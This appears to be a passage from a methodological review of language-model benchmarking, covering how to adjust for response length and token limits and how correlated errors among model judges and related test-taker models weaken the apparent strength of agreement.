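Here b is the gain per doubling and c is the adjusted lead. The best way to estimate b is to vary how long the same models may reason. Even then, an uncertainty of one point in b becomes three points in c after three doublings, so if b is 3 ± 1, the adjusted lead could be anywhere from 0 to 6.

The regression also needs models from both groups whose responses are similar in length. Suppose the untrained models write between 500 and 2,000 tokens and the trained ones between 4,000 and 16,000. There would be no data on scores between 2,000 and 4,000 tokens, or on how an untrained model would score at 8,000. If the benefit of length continued at 3 points per doubling, length would account for 9 points of the lead. If the benefit stopped at 2,000 tokens, length would account for only 3 points, and the adjusted lead would be 9.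 Adding more models with the same gap in length would make the estimate look more precise without showing which assumption is right.

Researchers can control for length by pairing each answer from a trained model with an answer of similar length to the same problem from an untrained model, and discarding answers without a partner. If the two groups' lengths hardly overlap, few pairs remain, which makes the gap visible, but those pairs are unusual. They match a trained model's shortest answers, often its easy successes, with an untrained model's longest ones, which are often failures. The comparison could then exaggerate the benefit of training.

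### Equal accuracy at different lengths

Response length sometimes differs when accuracy does not. Rao, Rachuri and Vemuri (2026), in *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers*, asked models to combine true and false values using logical operators. Some operators were familiar, such as AND and OR, and others had invented names, such as TARN. The prompt defined each one in a table. On chains of five operations, GPT-4o answered 99.5% correctly with both kinds, but averaged 141 tokens for the familiar operators and 343 for those with invented names. It answered every AND and OR problem with a single token.

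An adjustment that divided accuracy by length would rate GPT-4o less than half as good with the new operators as with the familiar ones, though it solved nearly all the problems. The difference in length is more useful as evidence of how it solved them. Rao and colleagues think that the model had internalised the familiar operators and had to work through the others. The prompt asked for only "True" or "False", which explains some of the brevity, but short answers were right for AND and often wrong for TARN. In one experiment with chains of two operations, GPT-4o used about 8 tokens and got 33% of the TARN problems right. Telling it to show its work raised its accuracy to 100% and its length to about 502 tokens.

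Psychologists sometimes use response time to distinguish between people who get the same test items right. Xu and colleagues adapted one of their methods to language models. It extends item response theory by estimating each model's speed as well as its ability, and how the two are related. Because more able models in their sample wrote more, the method tends to raise the estimated ability of models with longer reasoning. For example, one Qwen model solved 14 of the 30 problems in AIME 2025, averaging 5,922 tokens of reasoning, and ranked above another that solved 15 with an average of 5,168.

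Including response length helped predict results on new problems, with an average error of 0.183 compared with 0.269 for a model based on accuracy alone. This supports using length to estimate ability when there are few items. Xu and colleagues' ability estimates also varied less between parts of MATH-500. They cite this as evidence of validity, but it is evidence of reliability. A model's wordiness is stable, so including length would make estimates more repeatable even if length had nothing to do with ability. A leaderboard that worked this way would also give developers a reason to make their models write more.

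### Answers that hit the limit

A token limit can cut off a model's answers and make the resulting low score look like an inability to reason. Rao and colleagues first ran their test with a limit of 256 tokens. GPT-4o scored 98% on the operator XOR and 44% on ZENT, an operator with an invented name and exactly the same definition. The unfamiliar name had led the model to write longer answers, which the limit cut off. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, the model scored 100% on ZENT.

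To separate the two kinds of failure, researchers can split accuracy into two parts:

accuracy = share of answers finished × accuracy on finished answers

Suppose model A finishes 60 of 100 problems within the length limit and gets 54 right, while model B finishes all 100 and gets 60 right. B has the higher score, but A is right on 90% of the problems it finishes. That 90% probably overestimates A's accuracy without the limit, because the unfinished problems are likely to be harder. We know only that A would solve between 54 and 94 of the 100 problems.

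*Beyond Accuracy* (Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues, 2026) separates wrong answers from unfinished ones on CogniLoad, a set of puzzles about keeping track of several people's changing circumstances. Many of the less efficient models finished their answers but got them wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash were usually right when they finished, but they often ran out of tokens, even with a limit of 32,768 for the prompt and answer together.

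Cut-off answers may also explain some reports that too much reasoning lowers a model's accuracy. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on stories in which characters hold beliefs about one another's beliefs. On the most complex set, the accuracy of OpenAI's o3 fell from 0.838 at the lowest reasoning effort to 0.693 at the highest. The researchers concluded that prolonged reasoning hurts performance on such tasks. But they limited output to 2,048 tokens wherever they could. DeepSeek-R1's errors on the same stories clustered at 8,000 to 10,000 characters, roughly 2,000 to 2,500 tokens of English, so many of its answers may have been incomplete.

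Gong and colleagues also stopped Qwen3-8B's reasoning at 1,500 tokens and made it answer at once. Its accuracy was 0.706, compared with 0.481 with its normal reasoning and 0.558 with none. This is fairly good evidence that moderate reasoning helps on these stories. It doesn't establish that long reasoning lowers accuracy, because forcing an early answer also yields answers in cases where the model would otherwise have reached the output limit before finishing. A rerun with a much higher output limit, reporting how many answers were unfinished, would show whether long reasoning itself lowers accuracy.

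### Do rankings change at equal budgets?

Giving every model the same token budget removes the need for a statistical adjustment for length, but the ranking can depend on the budget. Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026), in *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, tested four open models at seven limits from 64 to 4,096 tokens. The table shows the most accurate model and its accuracy at four of these limits. GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions.

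| Token limit | GSM8K | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | Llama 3.3 70B, 62.4% | Llama 3.3 70B, 21.3% | Llama 3 8B, 7.1% |
| 512 | GPT-OSS 20B, 79.2% | Llama 3.3 70B, 49.4% | Llama 3 8B, 21.2% |
| 1,024 | GPT-OSS 20B, 92.3% | Llama 3.3 70B, 63.3% | Llama 3.3 70B, 40.9% |
| 4,096 | GPT-OSS 20B, 94.9% | GPT-OSS 20B, 70.8% | GPT-OSS 20B, 51.0% |

The reversal on GSM8K is convincing. At 256 tokens, Llama 3.3 70B led GPT-OSS 20B by almost 14 points, and at 1,024 it was at least 12 points behind. The reversal is less clear on the other two benchmarks, because GPT-OSS's leads at 4,096 tokens were not statistically significant. The small Llama model's success on GPQA also means little, because the questions have four options and blind guessing would score about 25%, more than any model managed at 512 tokens. At that limit, the scores mostly reflect which models finished answering.

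Unfinished answers still affected the ranking at 4,096 tokens. Qwen3 32B failed to finish 59.7% of the GPQA questions, compared with 0.5% for Llama 3.3 70B. GPT-OSS led on the full MATH-500 set, but Qwen led with 86.7% on the problems that all four models finished. Counting only those problems may favour Qwen, because it probably finished the ones that were easier for it. On the 71 GPQA questions that every model finished, GPT-OSS scored 85.9% and Qwen 64.8%, so GPT-OSS's lead on GPQA was not due only to its shorter answers.

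Guedes de Souza and Panisson also report that models sometimes answered an item correctly under one token limit but incorrectly under a higher one. This happened on 3% to 19% of items even after the researchers excluded unfinished answers, and they call it overthinking. However, they set the models to always choose the most probable token, and raising the limit doesn't change the prompt. A model that finishes within 1,024 tokens should therefore write the same answer under a limit of 2,048. Small variations between runs, which can occur even at this setting, are a more likely explanation.

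Models with similar average response lengths may have had different token limits. Zeng and colleagues report that their method can outperform Gemini 3.1 Pro under matched reasoning-length budgets. One version of their 8-billion-parameter model scored 68.3% with an average of 2,313 tokens, and Gemini scored 54.4% with 1,586. But in the same results, a trillion-parameter Kimi model scored 0% on AIME with an average of exactly 2,048 tokens, which suggests that a limit cut off every answer. Gemini scored 10% on AIME with an average of 2,020 tokens. Zeng and colleagues allowed their own models 8,192 tokens. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about which model reasons better, either in general or when reasoning briefly.

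Another approach is to divide the number of correct answers by the number of tokens. When Kaiser and colleagues ranked 25 models this way on CogniLoad, the ranking had a Spearman correlation of only 0.63 with the ranking by accuracy. GPT-5 was more accurate than o3 (92% compared with 89%) but gave fewer correct answers per thousand tokens (0.13 compared with 0.15). This measure is useful for estimating costs, but it can't replace accuracy. A model that used 100 tokens per question and got 30% right would score 3.0, more than twenty times as much as GPT-5, despite getting 70% of the questions wrong.

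Efficiency rankings were also more consistent across benchmarks than accuracy rankings. Among 14 models on four benchmarks, the median correlation was 0.64 for efficiency and 0.34 for accuracy. Efficiency therefore appears to be better measured by the usual test of convergent validity, although the agreement may largely arise because models differ so much in response length and the same models are wordy on every benchmark.

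Token budgets also only roughly equalise effort. Computation per token grows roughly with the number of parameters a model uses, so at the same limit Llama 3.3 70B can do about nine times as much computation as Llama 3 8B. Prices per token also differ, and Du and colleagues found that small, wordy models can cost more per task than larger models with a higher price per token. Models could therefore rank differently at equal cost than at equal length.

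## What agreement between models shows

Benchmark research uses language models as both judges and test-takers. Judges score answers, and researchers often cite agreement among several of them as evidence that the scores are sound. Test-takers supply the scores from which researchers calculate correlations, factors and group differences, with each model counting as one observation. Both uses normally assume that the models are independent. If models tend to make the same mistakes, agreement among judges is weaker evidence than it looks, and 50 tested models provide less information than 50 unrelated ones would. Adjusting for response length doesn't correct for near-copies among the tested models or for errors that the judges share.

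### Correcting agreement for chance

Two raters can agree often simply because both usually give the same verdict. Suppose two judge models mark 100 answers like this:

| | Judge 2 passes | Judge 2 fails |
|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 passes | 83 | 7 |
| Judge 1 fails | 7 | 3 |

Each judge passes 90 answers, and they agree on 86. But two judges that each passed a random 90% would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds that level, as a share of the most it could:

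κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here κ = (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.22. It is low because, of the ten answers that one judge fails, the other fails only three. Cohen's kappa calculates chance agreement from how often each rater gives each verdict, so it depends on the mix of answers as well as on the judges, and values from different benchmarks aren't directly comparable. The Brennan–Prediger kappa in the review by Bean and colleagues calculates chance agreement from the number of possible answers alone.

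Norman and colleagues compared raw agreement with kappa for their 21 judges. On MT-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the same answer as human raters 84.9% of the time, but its kappa was only 0.511. Every judge's kappa was 34 to 41 points below its raw agreement. They attribute this gap to chance agreement, but that can't be the whole explanation. Chance agreement would have to be 69% to reduce 0.849 to 0.511, and they describe the labels as balanced between the first answer, the second answer and a tie, which implies chance agreement between a third and a half. Their raw figure leaves out comparisons that people called a tie, so disagreement about ties probably explains much of the rest of the gap.

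The same study found that some judges gave repeatable but biased verdicts. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash both had a test–retest reliability above 0.95. The researchers showed each pair of answers in both orders, so an unbiased judge would have chosen each position half the time. Qwen chose one position about 69% of the time and Gemini about 63%. Agreement with people on one benchmark was also a poor guide to accuracy on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench, which records people's preferences, and 20th on JudgeBench, which records whether answers are objectively correct.

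### When two models give the same wrong answer

Kappa rises both when two models answer the same questions correctly and when they make the same mistakes. Error agreement measures how often two models give the same wrong answer on questions they both get wrong.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured it on two large sets of multiple-choice results:

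| Source of results | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

The random baseline is easy to exceed because wrong options are rarely equally tempting. Exam setters often choose them to catch common mistakes, so two people who both answered wrongly would probably also pick the same wrong option more than a third of the time.

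On the Open LLM Leaderboard, error agreement was about 7 points higher for models from the same company and 8 points higher for models with the same architecture. On HELM, accuracy mattered more than sharing a company, which raised agreement by 2 points. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on errors about 13 points more often than two average models.

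This regression doesn't show why more accurate models share more errors. They may fail mainly on the hardest questions, where one wrong option is especially plausible, or their developers may use increasingly similar training data. Errors in the answer key could also contribute. If the key is wrong on 20 questions and two models both answer those questions correctly, the benchmark counts 20 shared errors. Those 20 are about 7% of the total for two weak models that are both marked wrong on 300 questions, but half the total for two strong models that are both marked wrong on 40.

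Some models may also be more closely related than outsiders know. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the HELM questions that both missed. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two models.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built a measure of similarity called CAPA, which corrects for accuracy, treats different wrong answers as disagreement, and uses the probability that each model gives to each option. It follows the kappa formula, with these two ingredients:

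observed agreement = the average over questions of p₁(A)p₂(A) + p₁(B)p₂(B) + …

chance agreement = c₁c₂ + (1 − c₁)(1 − c₂) × the average of 1 / (number of options − 1)

Here p₁(A) is the probability the first model assigns to option A, and c₁ is the average probability it assigns to the correct option. If this average is 0.7 for both models and every question has four options, chance agreement is 0.49 + 0.09/3 = 0.52. If observed agreement is 0.64, CAPA is (0.64 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52) = 0.25.

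Measuring agreement by probabilities instead of top choices keeps near-ties from counting as total disagreement. Suppose one model gives two options 49% and 51%, and another gives them 51% and 49%. Their top choices differ, although their probabilities are almost identical.

Two models can have a positive CAPA without sharing misconceptions, because the chance formula ignores differences in difficulty between questions. Suppose both models always answer the easy half of the questions correctly and guess at random among four options on the hard half. Observed agreement is then 0.625 and chance agreement is 0.4375, which gives a CAPA of 0.33. Error agreement would be one in three, as random guessing predicts.

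Goel and colleagues used CAPA to test whether judges favour models like themselves. They gave 39 models 8,707 exam questions, once as multiple choice and once without options, and had nine judge models mark the free-form answers without seeing the reference answers. Judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, and the correlation between similarity and marks averaged 0.84. When the researchers adjusted for accuracy on the multiple-choice version, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%).

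This happens when a judge has the same wrong answer as a related model, even if it doesn't recognise or prefer that model. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern when they used a judge's answers as the answer key. The key inflated the scores of models less accurate than the judge, especially those from the same company, and lowered the scores of more accurate models, which lost marks where the judge was wrong.

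### Agreement with other models and agreement with people

In *Agreement Is Not Validity*, Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues (2026) had three models label the causes of school pupils' mathematics errors in 100 segments of tutoring dialogue. The labels included a conceptual gap, a calculation slip, and "not applicable" for cases with too little evidence. Two people labelled the same segments independently, then resolved their 29 disagreements without seeing the models' labels.

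| Comparison | Kappa |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 5 with one another | 0.755 to 0.781 |
| Each model with the human consensus | 0.524 to 0.597 |
| Majority vote of the models with the human consensus | 0.568 |
| The two people before discussion | 0.588 |

The top row alone could make the labels look accurate. The models agree less with people than with each other, but this gap could arise without any shared mistakes. Suppose each model's scores correlate 0.8 with the truth, and the human labels, which are noisier, correlate 0.5 with it. If all the errors are independent, two models will correlate 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 with each other, but only 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 with the human labels. Some noise in the human labels is likely here, because the two people agreed only modestly with each other.

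The direction of the errors is better evidence of a shared bias. Whatever the human label was, the models' most common mistake was to choose "conceptual gap". People chose "not applicable" for 21% of segments, while the models chose it for only 9% to 10%. In one segment, the recording cut off a pupil's answer halfway through a division. The human labelers declined to diagnose it, but all three models diagnosed a conceptual gap.

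All three models had the same instructions and the same 17 worked examples, which may have caused some of this bias. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (Beesetty, November 2026) shows how much instructions can matter. In that study, Claude Sonnet 5 classified the mistakes that 12 models made on mathematics problems in 11 languages. One category covered cases where a model identifies a necessary detail and later drops or misuses it. Native speakers reviewed 179 of the transcripts. They agreed with Claude almost perfectly on whether answers were correct (κ = 0.932), but little more than chance would produce on whether a mistake belonged to this category (κ = 0.093). Raw agreement on the category was 50.7%, compared with 45.7% expected by chance, so the low kappa isn't an artifact of the formula.

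To check whether the category was too vague for anyone to apply, Beesetty recruited a second group of native speakers, who agreed with the first at κ = 0.659 on the cases that both groups could decide. When Beesetty gave the judge model the same instructions as the people, its agreement with the second group on 106 cases rose from 0.147 to 0.636. The main problem was evidently the original prompt rather than the model. However, both groups of people had seen the same illustrative example, so part of their agreement may come from a shared narrow reading of the category.

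The comparison also exposed a fault in the benchmark. The Bengali and Chinese versions of two problems didn't mention that a group of puppies had spots. The stored answer was 89%, but the translated text supported 11%. The judge classified 27 of the 32 answers to these problems as dropped details, while the two groups of reviewers did so for 4 and 8. Another judge given the same stored answer could easily have made the same mistake, and agreement between the two judges would have hidden the fault.

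*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) found a similar pattern on a larger scale. On all seven of its datasets with graded scales, model judges agreed more with one another than with human labels. The paper also examined the most confident errors of Jev, a fast classifier that returns probabilities without explanation. Ordinary judge models gave the same wrong verdict as Jev 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if the errors had been independent. Rao and Callison-Burch note that noisy labels could produce this agreement. They add that a common offset could too, since Jev and the ordinary judge models all gave lower scores on average than people did on six of the seven datasets.

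### How many independent judges a panel contains

Suppose two judges each get 80% of yes-or-no questions right. What their agreement proves depends on how strongly their errors correlate:

| Correlation between errors | How often they agree | How often they are right when they agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68% | 94% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 86% |
| 1 | 100% | 80% |

For judges of a given accuracy, the more often they agree, the less evidence each agreement provides. In the bottom row, the second judge adds no evidence beyond what the first provides.

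A formula from survey statistics extends this to larger panels. If k judges have equally variable errors with an average correlation of r, their average is as precise as that of this many independent judges:

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Three judges whose errors have a correlation r of 0.77 are equivalent to 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77), or about 1.2, independent judges. As the panel grows, the equivalent number of independent judges approaches 1/r, so a thousand such judges would be equivalent to about 1.3.

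The figure of 0.77 comes from *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026), in which GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro forecast the answers to 568 yes-or-no questions about future events. The figure probably overstates how alike the models are, because Spiro defined error as the forecast minus the outcome, so the same outcome enters every model's error. If half the events happened and each model's forecasts were unrelated random numbers with a standard deviation of 0.2, the errors would still correlate at 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.04) = 0.86.

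Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the errors of nine actual judges, which were models from seven families. Each model decided whether one statement followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was the majority view of 100 people. On the main dataset of 1,000 items, the average error correlation was 0.391, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of items and the best single judge on 71.8%. On another dataset, the best judge beat the panel by 84.2% to 77.7%. All nine judges agreed on 319 items of the main dataset and were wrong on 29 of them.

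Some of the overlap comes from items that are difficult for everyone. Kohli adjusted for this by grouping items by how much people disagreed about them, which explained only 7% to 14% of the panel's shortfall on the main dataset. The true share is probably larger, because an item that people find easy may still be hard for models. By the same formula, human annotators on the main dataset had an effective number of 5.8, but that comparison favours people because their own majority defined the right answers.

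The effective number also doesn't reflect errors that are the same on every item. If every judge scores every answer one point too low, the errors don't vary, so they don't affect the correlation. A panel could look highly independent and still have the kind of offset that Rao and Callison-Burch found.

A common remedy is to choose judges from different companies. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why this may not help much. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of r, the share of false claims that both accept is:

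p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models each accept 10% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, they both accept the same 4.2% of false claims. Replacing one with a less similar model that lowers the correlation to 0.26 reduces this share to 3.3%, but if the new model has an error rate of 15%, the share is 4.3%. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models using probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal state. Pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 with one kind of probe, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of probe, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

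### Shared correctness or shared error

Models can also agree because they are right. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, argues that agreement is a good sign that an answer is correct when models solve a problem separately and their wrong answers differ. Liu had one model write 12 solutions to each of the 30 problems in AIME 2024. The model's most common answer was right 36.7% of the time, while the answer favoured by four models from different companies was right 56.7% of the time, the highest score possible for any method of choosing among the 12 solutions.

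The four models rarely all gave the same wrong answer in mathematics. They never did on AIME and did on only 0.4% of MATH-500 problems, compared with 3.0% on GPQA and 14.3% on MMLU-Pro. An AIME answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999, so models seldom arrive at the same wrong one by accident, whereas Kohli's judges had only three labels to choose from. Liu attributes the high figure for MMLU-Pro to its multiple-choice format, which makes wrong answers coincide more often, but accidental agreement should be more common on GPQA, which has only four options while MMLU-Pro has up to ten. The panel's accuracy on MMLU-Pro was only 46%, which is surprisingly low for models of this strength. A scoring fault could have marked some shared right answers as wrong.

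To separate the two explanations, researchers need evidence other than the agreement itself. The most direct method is to check a random sample of the cases where the models agree, using a calculation, a later outcome or people who haven't seen the models' verdicts. Reviewing only the disagreements takes less work but can't reveal an error that all the models share. If reviewers check 100 agreed cases and find no mistakes, the true error rate among such cases is probably below about 3%.

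Another method is to plant errors in correct answers and count how many each judge misses. If two judges each miss 20% of the errors, and their misses are independent, they would both miss 4% of them. If they both missed 15%, that would be strong evidence of shared blind spots, provided the errors are about equally hard to spot.

Gorbett and colleagues describe a test for shared errors that doesn't require knowing the right answers. It presents each model with pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". If two models both accept both claims, they have accepted the same false one. Suppose two models both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and both also accept the true claim in 6 of those 10. The test detects those six shared errors but misses the other four, in which at least one model accepts only the false claim. The test therefore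 gives a minimum count of shared errors, and a panel of models that passes may still share many.

Standard reliability statistics also can't show how accurate a model judge is. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark short science answers against ten-point checklists. The correct marks were already known. A common measure of internal consistency was 0.522 for the judge's marks and 0.523 for the correct ones. In a simulation with the judge's error rate held constant, the same measure ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how much the answers varied in quality, so it mostly reflected the set of answers rather than the judge.

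### Tested models as related observations

When models are the test-takers, relatives can make a weak result look like a strong one. Here are invented scores on two benchmarks for four unrelated models and a family of four:

| | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated model 1 | 40 | 40 |
| Unrelated model 2 | 40 | 60 |
| Unrelated model 3 | 60 | 40 |
| Unrelated model 4 | 60 | 60 |
| Each of the four family members | 80 | 80 |

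The correlation between the benchmarks is 0.64 and not statistically significant (p = 0.24) when only one member of the family is included. Including all four raises it to 0.82 and makes it significant (p = 0.01), although the other three add no new information about how the benchmarks are related.

Resampling by family corrects the margin of error. A computer draws families at random, with replacement, until it has as many families as the original sample, and keeps every member of each. It then recalculates the correlation and repeats the process thousands of times. The middle 95% of the resulting correlations gives the interval. This example has five families, counting each unrelated model as one, so about a third of the samples will leave out the family of four. The correlation in those samples will often be near zero, which makes the interval wide.

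Desai and colleagues calculated their margins of error this way. The same idea applies to studies that compare pairs of models. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compares 38 models, which form 703 pairs. Each model appears in 37 of those pairs, so the study resamples models instead of pairs.

In a factor analysis, a quirk shared by one family of models can look like an ability. If the family mishandles the answer format of three benchmarks, all its models will score low on those three, and the analysis may produce a factor that links them. Two versions of InstructGPT had a similar influence on the reasoning factor that Burnell and colleagues found.

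Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBattery*, guarded against this in several ways when they gave psychological tasks to 54 models from 23 families. They repeated their factor analysis on 2,000 samples of whole families, and recalculated their main comparisons with each family left out in turn. In a task that involves reporting whether a letter matches the one two places earlier, the rate of wrongly reported matches was 25.7 percentage points higher for models than for people. The gap stayed between 22.6 and 26.9 points whichever family was left out. Finally, they tested whether grouping tasks by psychological ability, such as working memory, helped predict the scores of families left out of the analysis. Those groups did not predict the scores reliably better than random groups of the same size.

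Other results depend more on which models are included. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) uses 29 models from 17 families to test whether translated benchmarks predict scores on tests written in the local language. Four of the links between the two kinds of test stayed significant whichever family the researchers removed, but two lost significance without the Qwen models. Including models from the same family can also affect rankings. *The One-Word Census* (2026) ranks 105 models by how unusual their one-word answers are compared with those of the other models. Removing the other GPT models from the comparison moved GPT-5.6 Sol from 25th place to 17th.

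Resampling can't correct a comparison between groups of models when the groups are themselves model families. If eight of the ten models with reasoning training come from one developer, their lead may come from something else that developer does well. It is better to compare models with and without the training within each of several families, and check whether the difference has the same sign in most of them.

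The method also treats different families as independent, which is only roughly true. Among 17 models that answer questions about images, *Hidden Clones* (2026) reports an average correlation between models' right and wrong answers of 0.67 within families and 0.53 across them, and estimates that the 17 are worth fewer than three independent voters. That estimate applies to voting, not to studies of how benchmarks correlate. Questions that are hard for every model make a vote less reliable, but they affect comparisons between models much less because they lower all the scores together.

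Researchers also have to know which models are related. Developers don't always disclose what they built a model from, as the near-identical errors of text-unicorn and Palmyra suggest. *PhyloLM* (2024) adapts a method biologists use to build family trees, and it largely recovers known model families from the models' outputs alone. Researchers could use such a tree to check their assumed families, then repeat the resampling with the revised groups.
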